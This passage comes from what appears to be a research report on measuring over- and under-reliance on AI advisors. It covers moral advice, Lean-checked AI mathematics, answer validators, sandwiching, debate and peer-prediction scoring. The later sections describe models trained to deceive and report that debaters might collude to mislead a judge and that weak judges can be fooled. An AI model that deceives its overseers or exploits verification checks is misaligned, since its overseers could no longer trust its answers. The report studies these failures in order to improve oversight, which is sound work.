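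The changed cases matter most, because a user could repeat the advisor's explanation from memory. It is also important to test users without the AI, since they might make better moral decisions with an advisor for years and be no better at making them alone. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's conclusion that AI makes it easier to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent.

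This test also has a weakness, because a person can understand a bad reason well. Hills counts someone as having moral understanding only if their conclusion is true and their reason is what makes it true. Without a moral answer key, the evaluator can check neither. Articulate people will do well whatever they decided. If Krügel and colleagues are right that people find reasons after following advice, the reasons in a good defence may have played no part in the decision. Also asking the same questions before people receive the advice would at least show what changed.

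The test can also penalise sensible deference. Peter may be right to accept that a remark was sexist even if he can't explain why, but he would fail the test. The evaluator should treat a low score as a sign that he has learned little from the advice, and use other evidence to judge whether he should have followed it.

### Asking again weeks later

Measuring reliance by whether people later endorse their decisions fits the view that right answers come from a person's own considered values. The evaluator should ask people who rejected the advice as well as those who followed it, because regret after ignoring good advice is a sign of under-reliance. She should ask whether they decided well given what they knew at the time. Otherwise, a son who moved his mother into a care home may approve of the decision only because she happened to make a friend there.

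The main objection is that persuasion can produce endorsement. Suppose one advisor's recommendations fit its users' considered values in 40% of cases, but it is so persuasive that users later endorse 90% of those recommendations and 60% of the rest. Its endorsement rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72%. A second advisor's recommendations fit its users' values in 80% of cases, but it argues plainly, and users endorse 70% of the recommendations that fit and 10% of the rest. Its rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%, lower than the first advisor's even though its recommendations fit twice as often. McGrath's record of how often one comes to share a friend's view has the same weakness if the friend is a skilled persuader.

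Waiting longer may not help. Short conversations with language models have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction had hardly changed two months later. People may also not notice the influence. One participant in Venerina and colleagues' study said in an interview that the AI had made its position clearer and given a bit of a hint, but felt the decision was entirely their own.

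Randomising the direction of the advice gives a partial answer. For hypothetical or low-stakes dilemmas with two defensible options, the evaluator has the advisor argue for one option to half the participants and for the other to the rest. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, this produced a 43-point gap between the two groups straight after the advice. If a gap of that size shrank to 5 points after a month, most of the influence would not have survived reflection. If it stayed at 43, many people would be endorsing whichever option the advisor happened to argue for, so their endorsement would be weak evidence of their values.

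Before asking for endorsement, the evaluator could also show each person the strongest argument for the option they rejected. A choice they keep after seeing it has more support than one made without seeing an opposing argument. People who switch, however, may only be yielding to the latest argument. The evaluator could measure how often that happens by varying which side's argument comes last.

### Noticing a conflict of values

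The last test checks whether users can tell when advice conflicts with their values. The evaluator first records a person's values, then shows her a mix of advice that fits them and advice that subtly appeals to other values, and asks her to mark the advice that conflicts with her own. If she marks 60% of the conflicting advice and 20% of the rest, she can tell them apart to some extent, but if she marks 60% of both, she is only suspicious of advice in general.

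The advisors in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* would suit such a test, though the existing results suggest that it could be hard. Two of them recommended the same conclusion, one for the participant's own reasons and one for reasons that appealed to the competing value. Participants chose them almost equally often (31% and 29%). They may have missed the difference, or noticed it and not minded. A direct question could show which explanation is right, which their choices alone can't.

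Moral advice from an AI may change a user's values, so an evaluator needs a record of them from before the first conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI, describes users who asked the AI to approve their spending, dating and career choices, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. They often adopted its moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards, without reasoning about them independently. An evaluator who first measured these users' values afterwards would find no conflict with the advice. Even an earlier record may be misleading, since a questionnaire about values in general can miss what a person cares about in a particular case.

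A conflict between an advisor's values and a person's own also isn't always a reason to reject the advice. A father who values obedience above almost everything may recognise that an advisor puts his daughter's freedom first and still be right to let the advice change his mind. The evaluator should therefore score whether someone notices the conflict, and record separately what they do about it.

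## Answers to open research questions

An open question in mathematics is simpler in one respect than the son's dilemma, because its answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. The mathematician in the earlier example couldn't tell whether her advisor's two-hundred-page argument proved the conjecture, because the argument had no formal version. If the advisor supplies one, a computer can check every step. She then only has to decide whether the formal statement means what she thinks it means, which is usually much easier than following the proof.

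### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the system, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one the author meant to prove.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the attempt also covers 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but nobody could prove it. People therefore tend to notice when a statement is too strong, because the proof fails,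 but a statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the reader gets a valid certificate for a weaker theorem.

This happened in 2026 with OpenAI's Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a committee of five experts, to whom OpenAI gave the proof, spent early November checking that the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

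They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, so a physicist can still safely use it, but a prize committee that relied on the submission to decide who deserved credit would be misled.

Some formal statements are easy to check. The results OpenAI released in October 2026 include a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to exclude before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to check. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean,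 but the definitions behind it take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the ones that matter. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since many possible slips would have made the statement false.

Running the check can be difficult too. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena author's computer ran out of memory while checking it. The check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reader without such a machine has to trust someone else's report of the result.

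The kernel itself can have bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. After two rounds of repairs in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more kernels so that users can recheck a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that its own logic is consistent, and another is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language. As with a panel of advisors, several kernels are much safer than one only if they are unlikely to share a mistake. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

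For practical purposes, an evaluator can add a theorem to an answer key if a computer has checked its proof and someone has carefully read its statement.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

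About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main result would be over-relying on the label, and could discover the mistake by reading the formal statement.

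The other 55%, about 400 manuscripts, had no code. In February, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The day after the October release, it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on the construction in that manuscript. None of the three had Lean code.

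Three in 722 is 0.4%, but this is a floor on the error rate. It counts only the mistakes that somebody had found by the next day, when few people can have read more than a handful of the manuscripts closely. The number found depends on how much checking people have done:

share found wrong = true share wrong × share of papers checked × chance that a check finds the error

Nobody knows how much checking produced the reported error counts, so we can't determine the error rate from them. Suppose experts had closely read a random tenth of the 400 manuscripts without code, and a close reading catches 80% of fatal errors. Finding three faulty manuscripts would then suggest a total of about 3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8), or 38, which is more than 9% of the 400. If they had read half, the estimate would be about 8, or 2%. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 further proofs that needed repairs, which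 they call normal in research mathematics.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the rate, an evaluator should draw manuscripts at random and have experts check each one thoroughly. The sample should be random because volunteers read manuscripts on famous problems first, and these may be either more or less reliable than the rest.

Even a thorough reader misses some errors. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* cites the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians from June 2026, which warns that a convincing proof can contain an almost invisible mistake. The evaluator can estimate how many errors the experts missed by giving each manuscript to two of them, who work separately. Suppose that in a sample of 60 manuscripts the first expert finds 4 with fatal errors, the second finds 3, and 2 manuscripts are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first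 one's errors, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. Since she found 3, the total is probably about 6:

estimated total = 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6

The experts found 5 errors between them, so they probably missed one. The estimated error rate is 6 in 60, or 10%. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, both experts will miss the same ones and the true error rate will be higher.

A sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. With 5 errors found, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 18%. Even a sample with no errors would be compatible with about one faulty paper in twenty. If a share p of a large collection is wrong, the chance that n random papers are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% with n = 60 gives p = 4.9%. To rule out an error rate of 1% in the 400 manuscripts, the experts would have to check 211 of them and find no errors.

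Errors also come in clusters. One wrong sign led to three of the withdrawals, so counting them as independent failures would make the estimate look more precise than it is. The evaluator should record which manuscripts depend on which others, and group those that rely on the same work when calculating the interval.

Auditing the manuscripts with Lean code takes much less work, because the experts only have to read the statements and run the check. Manuscripts with and without Lean code need separate estimates. Pooling them would make the unchecked papers look more reliable than they are and the checked ones less reliable.

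### UQ and its validators

Most research questions have no formal version, and few evaluators can afford two experts for every answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to have AI systems do the first round of checking in *UQ*, a benchmark of 500 questions left unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most of the questions are about science and technology, but some are about history, puzzles or half-remembered science fiction novels.

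The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Simple rules removed 99% of them, keeping only questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. These criteria suggest that people cared about the questions and couldn't solve them. One language model then attempted each of the remaining 33,916 questions, and another judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle, and whether the attempt was probably wrong. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers helped choose the final 500.

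"Unsolved" here means unanswered on one network of websites. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) describes how an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, when it had found answers that were already online. An answer found this way is useful to the person who asked, and easier to check because a published source exists. But it isn't evidence that the advisor can solve problems that nobody has solved, so an evaluator should leave it out of the advisor's record on such problems.

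Nie and colleagues call their checking systems validators. The main one checks each answer in three stages. It first infers a question from the answer and compares it with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the whole answer is correct. A model makes each judgment three times, and an answer passes a stage only if all three judgments are favourable.

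To measure how well validators work, the researchers used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with an answer key that the validators didn't see. Only about 13% of the candidate answers were right. The validator whose approvals were most often right combined two models. It passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right. It classified 85.4% of all answers correctly, but rejecting every answer would have scored about 87%, so accuracy is a poor measure when nearly all answers are wrong. Comparing how often right and wrong answers pass is more useful. The three-stage validator that Nie and colleagues used on the unsolved questions passed about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, so a pass should roughly triple the odds that an answer is right.

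What that is worth depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

| Share of candidate answers that are right | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 4% | 11% |
| 13% (as on the exam) | 31% |
| 50% | 75% |

Testing the validator on the exam assumes that its error rates stay the same on unsolved questions. Nie and colleagues found similar accuracy on 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers, but that is a small sample, and questions that people have answered may differ from those no one has been able to answer. Exam questions also usually have short answers, whereas an unsolved question may need a long proof, with more steps where a mistake could go unnoticed.

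Answers to 144 questions passed the validator. Experts were then able to check 91 of those questions and found that 10 had a correct answer, or 11%, far below the 31% on the exam. The table suggests that this could be because only about 4% of the candidate answers were right. The validator may also have worked less well on these questions. For instance, it often failed to detect that an answer cited references that don't exist. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations, which call for different remedies.

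In August 2025, the best model's answers passed the validator on 15% of the questions. If 11% of those answers were right, the model had a correct, approved answer to fewer than 2% of the questions, though the validator also rejects about two thirds of right answers. The pass rate is therefore not a success rate. It also describes models more than a year old, and the models of late 2026 solve much harder problems. When more of an advisor's answers are right, an answer that passes the same validator is also more likely to be right, as the last row of the table shows.

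Validators are less suitable for comparing advisors. Simple validators overrated answers from their own model or related models, and several models ranked first under one validator but several places lower under another. The three-stage validator largely removed the bias and matched the true ranking on the exam. But an evaluator without an answer key couldn't have known which validator to trust, and Nie and colleagues leave the final ranking to human experts.

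### Predictions and ideas in empirical research

In an experimental science, the equivalent of checking a proof in Lean is running the experiment, which can take years. Researchers have therefore asked whether people or AI systems can predict which results will hold.

People can predict research results to some extent. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments that had appeared in *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen of the 21 findings held up (62%), and researchers trading on the outcomes in a prediction market had expected 63%. By 2024, AI systems had overtaken experts on at least one such task. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, describes a test in which neuroscientists and models saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The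 models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The models were also right more often when they were more confident, which gave users a reason to rely more on those predictions. But choosing between two written results is easier than saying what an experiment will find, and predicting the size of an effect, as in the policy trials described earlier, is a better test.

Replication rates are also a reason to hold human work to the same standard. A psychologist who refuses to build on an AI's answer because it has a 10% chance of being wrong, but builds on published findings without question, may be taking larger risks with the findings.

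Research ideas are harder to judge than predictions because they aren't true or false, so evaluators usually ask experts to rate them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had natural language processing researchers rate ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The raters found the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

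*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, tested whether the ratings would hold once the ideas were carried out. Forty-three researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

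The early ratings therefore did not hold up once people carried out the ideas. Someone who had chosen the AI's ideas because experts rated them higher would have looked like a good judge of advice at the start and over-reliant at the end. The ideas came from an older model and a single field, and the final scores were also expert opinions, based on a short paper rather than its later influence. Newer models may have narrowed or reversed the gap. To find out, an evaluator should have people carry out a random selection of ideas, including some that the raters disliked, because otherwise nobody learns whether the raters rejected good ones.

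### Rely, check or wait

A researcher who gets an answer to an open question can sensibly build on it now, check it first, or wait until others have checked it. Each choice has an expected loss compared with knowing the truth at once. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the work she would lose by building on a wrong answer, c the work a check takes, m the share of errors the check misses, and D the loss from delay.

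Cost of relying = p × L

Cost of checking = c + m × p × L

Cost of waiting = D

She should choose the lowest. (The last line assumes that others will have settled the matter by the time she resumes. If all three costs exceed what she could hope to gain, she should work on something else.)

Suppose she wants to use a theorem from an AI manuscript that has no Lean code. The audit estimates p at 10%. A colleague could check the proof in 10 working days but would miss a fifth of errors. All losses, including time spent checking, are measured in working days.

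| What she would build on the theorem | Work lost if it is wrong | Relying | Checking | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick calculation | 2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 30 | Rely |
| A year-long project | 200 | 20 | 14 | 30 | Check |
| The same project, with a Lean proof due next month | 200 | 20 | 14 | 8 | Wait |

The theorem and its chance of being wrong are the same in every row, so there is no single answer to whether a researcher should "trust" the manuscript.

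For the year-long project, checking is better than relying only if p exceeds 10 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or about 6%. The audit's interval ran from 3% to 18%, so a larger audit could change the decision. At 3%, the expected loss would be 6 days with relying and about 11 with checking. At 18%, it would be 36 days with relying and about 17 with checking.

If the manuscript has Lean code, the first check is to read the formal statement, because by Xena's count there is a 13% chance that the code doesn't cover the main theorem. If reading the statement takes half a day, it is clearly worth doing before a 200-day project. A full check is also getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper in Lean.

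A result is more likely to be wrong if it depends on other unchecked results. One of OpenAI's manuscripts offers an answer to a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that it relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when they wrote. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one fatal error would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. It makes sense to start by checking the results that the most other work depends on.

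The rule can also lead to too little checking when each researcher applies it alone. If 100 people each use the theorem for a quick calculation, each is right to rely on it, but together they risk 20 days of work, as much as the year-long project does. One shared check would take 14 days. Waiting has a similar weakness, because nothing gets settled if everyone waits for somebody else. Journals, funders or the developer therefore have good reason to pay for checks that no single user would find worthwhile.

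An evaluator can use the same figures in days to score reliance without knowing whether the theorem is true. A researcher who starts the year-long project without a check over-relies by 6 days, the difference between 20 and 14, even if the theorem turns out to be right. A researcher who has a colleague spend 10 days on the proof before anyone does a quick calculation under-relies by almost 10 days, even if the colleague finds an error.

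To test whether people can also tell sound proofs from faulty ones, the evaluator could give them a mix of manuscripts that have passed a Lean check and original versions of manuscripts that later had to be withdrawn or repaired. She would hide the Lean code, tell participants the overall error rate, the price of a check and what they stand to lose, and let them choose whether to check each manuscript. The withdrawn papers are well known, so she should ask participants which ones they recognise and exclude those answers.

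## Advisors that know more than those who judge them

An audit works only if the auditors can recognise a mistake. A superhuman advisor is more accurate in its field than any person available to check it, so when it disagrees with an expert, the expert is usually wrong. Expert opinion, the usual substitute for an answer key, therefore becomes misleading. Consistency checks can still expose the advisor's errors, but they can't confirm that an answer is correct.

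### Why agreement with experts stops working

Suppose experts are right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, an advisor is right on a share a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

The last two rows of the table drop the assumption of independent errors.

| Advisor | Accuracy | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
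| As good as the experts | 80% | 68% |
| Better than the experts | 95% | 77% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| As good as the experts, shares half of their mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| Copies the experts | 80% | 100% |

An evaluator who ranks these advisors by agreement with the experts puts the copier first and can't tell the perfect advisor from one that is wrong on a fifth of the questions. More agreement means more accuracy only if the advisors' errors are independent of the experts' errors, and nobody can confirm that without an answer key.

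The same problem distorts reliance scores. The advisor that is right 95% of the time disagrees with the experts on 23 questions in 100, and it is right on 19 of those. If an expert switches to its answer on all 23, an evaluator who treats the experts' original answers as correct will count 23 cases of over-reliance, even though 19 of the switches corrected mistakes.

The majority of five experts with independent errors would be right 94% of the time, almost as often as the advisor, but a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

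### When overriding the advisor stops paying

An expert gains from overriding an advisor only on questions where she is more likely than the advisor to be right. Suppose she is right on 98% of the quarter of questions she knows best and 74% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Suppose also that the advisor is equally accurate on both groups. The table shows how many percentage points her overall accuracy changes if she overrides the advisor on a quarter of the questions instead of always following it.

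| Advisor's accuracy | She overrides on her best quarter | She overrides on a random quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +3.25 | −1.25 |
| 95% | +0.75 | −3.75 |
| 99% | −0.25 | −4.75 |

As the advisor improves, people gain less from good overrides and lose more from careless ones. Experimental results are consistent with this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI that outperformed them typically did worse than the AI alone.

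Overrides remain valuable if the advisor has weak areas and people can find them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several crowd workers. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. Leaving those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

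That gain depended on knowing in advance where the AI was weak. If the AI's confidence had been the same for everything, the researchers could not have found the 280 sentences. An evaluator of a superhuman advisor therefore needs to know whether people should rely on the advisor across a whole field, and whether it accurately reports the information it has, including how uncertain it is.

Jain and colleagues also measured over- and under-reliance on the 280 sentences by comparing workers who had help from the AI with those who had none. When the AI was right, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time, against 71.3% for those without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than those without help. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found did better than those without help when it was right (79.3%) and no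 worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

In a later round, the workers had improved with practice and the evidence no longer helped them, while seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The answer key came from careful human raters, so the study can't show what happens when an AI knows more than those raters.

### Non-experts with an AI that knows more

Researchers can simulate advice from a superhuman AI by studying people who know less than the AI they use. In a sandwiching experiment, a non-expert uses an AI to answer questions that are too hard for her, and experts who know the answers score the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when supervising the model.

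Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for their answer before and after talking to an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the model each person's four questions directly, it had answered exactly three correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

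The design also measured reliance, because it recorded participants' first answers. Participants moved further towards the model's answer when it was right. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to about 82% if it was right and to 69% if it was wrong. Participants gave the right final answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they also answered correctly in about 82% of the cases where the model was right.

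Compared with adopting all of the model's answers, participants lost about 13.5 points of accuracy by ending up wrong where the model had been right, and gained about 9.4 by ending up right where it had been wrong. The gain wasn't all their own work, because in 20 of the 72 cases behind it, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after getting the question wrong beforehand.

In an earlier, more encouraging sandwiching experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people using a model beat both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on general knowledge questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things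 the model doesn't.

Sandwiching can't test a superhuman advisor directly, because it needs experts who know the answers. It assumes that a non-expert with an expert-level AI is in much the same position as an expert with a superhuman one. Experts may be better at spotting weak arguments, but they may also face arguments that no human can follow, so sandwiching could either understate or overstate how well they would judge a superhuman advisor.

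### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one makes a false claim, the other has the ability and the incentive to expose it. The judge then only has to decide which argument held up, which may be easier than answering the question alone. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

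In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The study reports enough detail to calculate reliance. When the consultant argued against a participant's first answer, relative AI reliance was 0.75 and relative self-reliance was 0.49, meaning people switched in 75% of the cases where they should have and in 51% of those where they shouldn't have.

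Debate has no single advisor to follow, but the study reports how people's first answers changed. Participants with mainstream views abandoned about 13% of their right answers after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. They corrected wrong answers about equally often in both formats (43% and 42%). Debate therefore helped this group mainly by protecting right answers from bad advice. Among the sceptics, the two formats produced similar patterns.

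*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to chance. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the 95% interval for the nine-point difference in final accuracy is roughly −6 to 24 points.

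Other participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the result is too uncertain to establish that.

Replacing the human judges with weaker models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave in to the others more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

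The table compares the main human results. Recchia and colleagues also showed half of their participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, a simple form of debate. The figures for Jain and colleagues cover the sentences on which the AI was least confident.

| Study | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Did it measure over- and under-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
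| Jain and colleagues | Evidence the AI found | 69.3% | 73.3% | Yes, separately |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation | 55% | 69% | Yes, as movement towards right and wrong answers |
| Recchia and colleagues | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 55% | 73% | Yes, in the same way |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | Yes, as harmful and beneficial switches |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | No, the main results cover accuracy and confidence |

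Jain and colleagues also tried debate, showing workers one argument for each verdict. Debate had no detectable effect, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, perhaps because the workers ignored both arguments.

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, since real advisors choose their own answers. If an advisor is right 95% of the time, people who always follow it will be too. Judges who reach the right answer in 70% of debates would lower that accuracy if they used debate to overrule the advisor. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every such method with always following the advisor. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how accurate or honest the advisor is.

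Debate may also work less well as the gap between advisor and judge grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested four contests between stronger and weaker models. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four contests as the supervised model became stronger. The 2025 paper also warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

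An evaluator should first test any judge on questions with known answers because, as with UQ's validators, a pass means little until someone has measured how often wrong answers pass. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one model answered 513 difficult exam questions and another decided whether to accept each answer. When a GPT model was paired with a Gemini model, the judge accepted 73.5% of right first answers unchanged and 36.9% of wrong ones. When Claude Sonnet was paired with Claude Haiku, the figures were 25.0% and 32.1%, so acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right.

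### Using the advisors to score one another

If no judge is good enough, an evaluator can apply peer prediction to the advisors themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question. Another language model, which can be much weaker, then acts as a predictor. It estimates how likely each model was to give its answer, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. A model scores well if reading its answer improves these predictions:

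score of A = sum over the other models' answers B of [ln P(B after reading A) − ln P(B before)]

If reading A's answer raises the predictor's probability for B's answer from 10% to 40%, A scores ln 4 = 1.39. If it lowers that probability to 5%, A loses 0.69. With several predictors, the scores add up. The predictors also receive log scores, so they too do best by reporting their real probabilities.

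The method works if a good answer helps predict other answers more than a bad one does. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone with a wrong solution is less able to predict the right one.

Under Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. A model is honest here if it reports the answer it arrived at, whether or not that answer is true. Like the self-resolving market, the theorem assumes a common prior, which models trained on different data are unlikely to have.

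A second theorem replaces the common prior with large groups of models and predictors whose priors come from the same population. Dishonesty can then gain a model at most a small amount ε, with probability 1 − δ, if there are at least this many models and as many predictors:

(16K ÷ ε) × ln(K ÷ ε + N ÷ δ)

N is the number of possible answers. K is larger when one answer can reveal more about another, and when priors differ more. For K = 2, N = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,474 of each. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The training experiment used four models and one predictor.

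In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters, yet the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than retraining on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

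Other experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Model judges that rated the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the predictor, and it tended to improve as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on what it reads. A misleading answer then harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

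The same trend appeared with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human approval, to mislead people. Such training can raise approval without raising correctness.

The results varied by predictor size and subject. When a predictor with 0.5 billion parameters scored a model with 7 billion, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on 80% of questions, but this fell to 44% with a 3-billion-parameter predictor from the same family. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These correlations are discouraging for policy and moral advice, which have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

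The method can also fail if many models are deceptive. When two or three of the four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor scored the deceptive models higher than the honest ones. A much smaller predictor still scored the honest models higher when two were deceptive, but gave mixed results with three.

Errors that all or most of the models share are the biggest open problem. Suppose three models have learned the same mistake and a fourth gives the right answer. The predictor initially gives a 25% probability that a model will make the mistake. One model's mistaken answer raises that probability to 90% for the next model, which adds 1.28 to the first model's score. The right answer lowers the probability to 10%, which subtracts 0.92. The only correct model then scores worst, although all four were honest. This is especially likely to happen to the most advanced model, because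 it may have knowledge that no other model has.

The experiments couldn't test this case fully. They used existing exam questions with known answers, so the large gap was between the predictor and the models, not between the models and human experts.

### Whether success on checkable questions carries over

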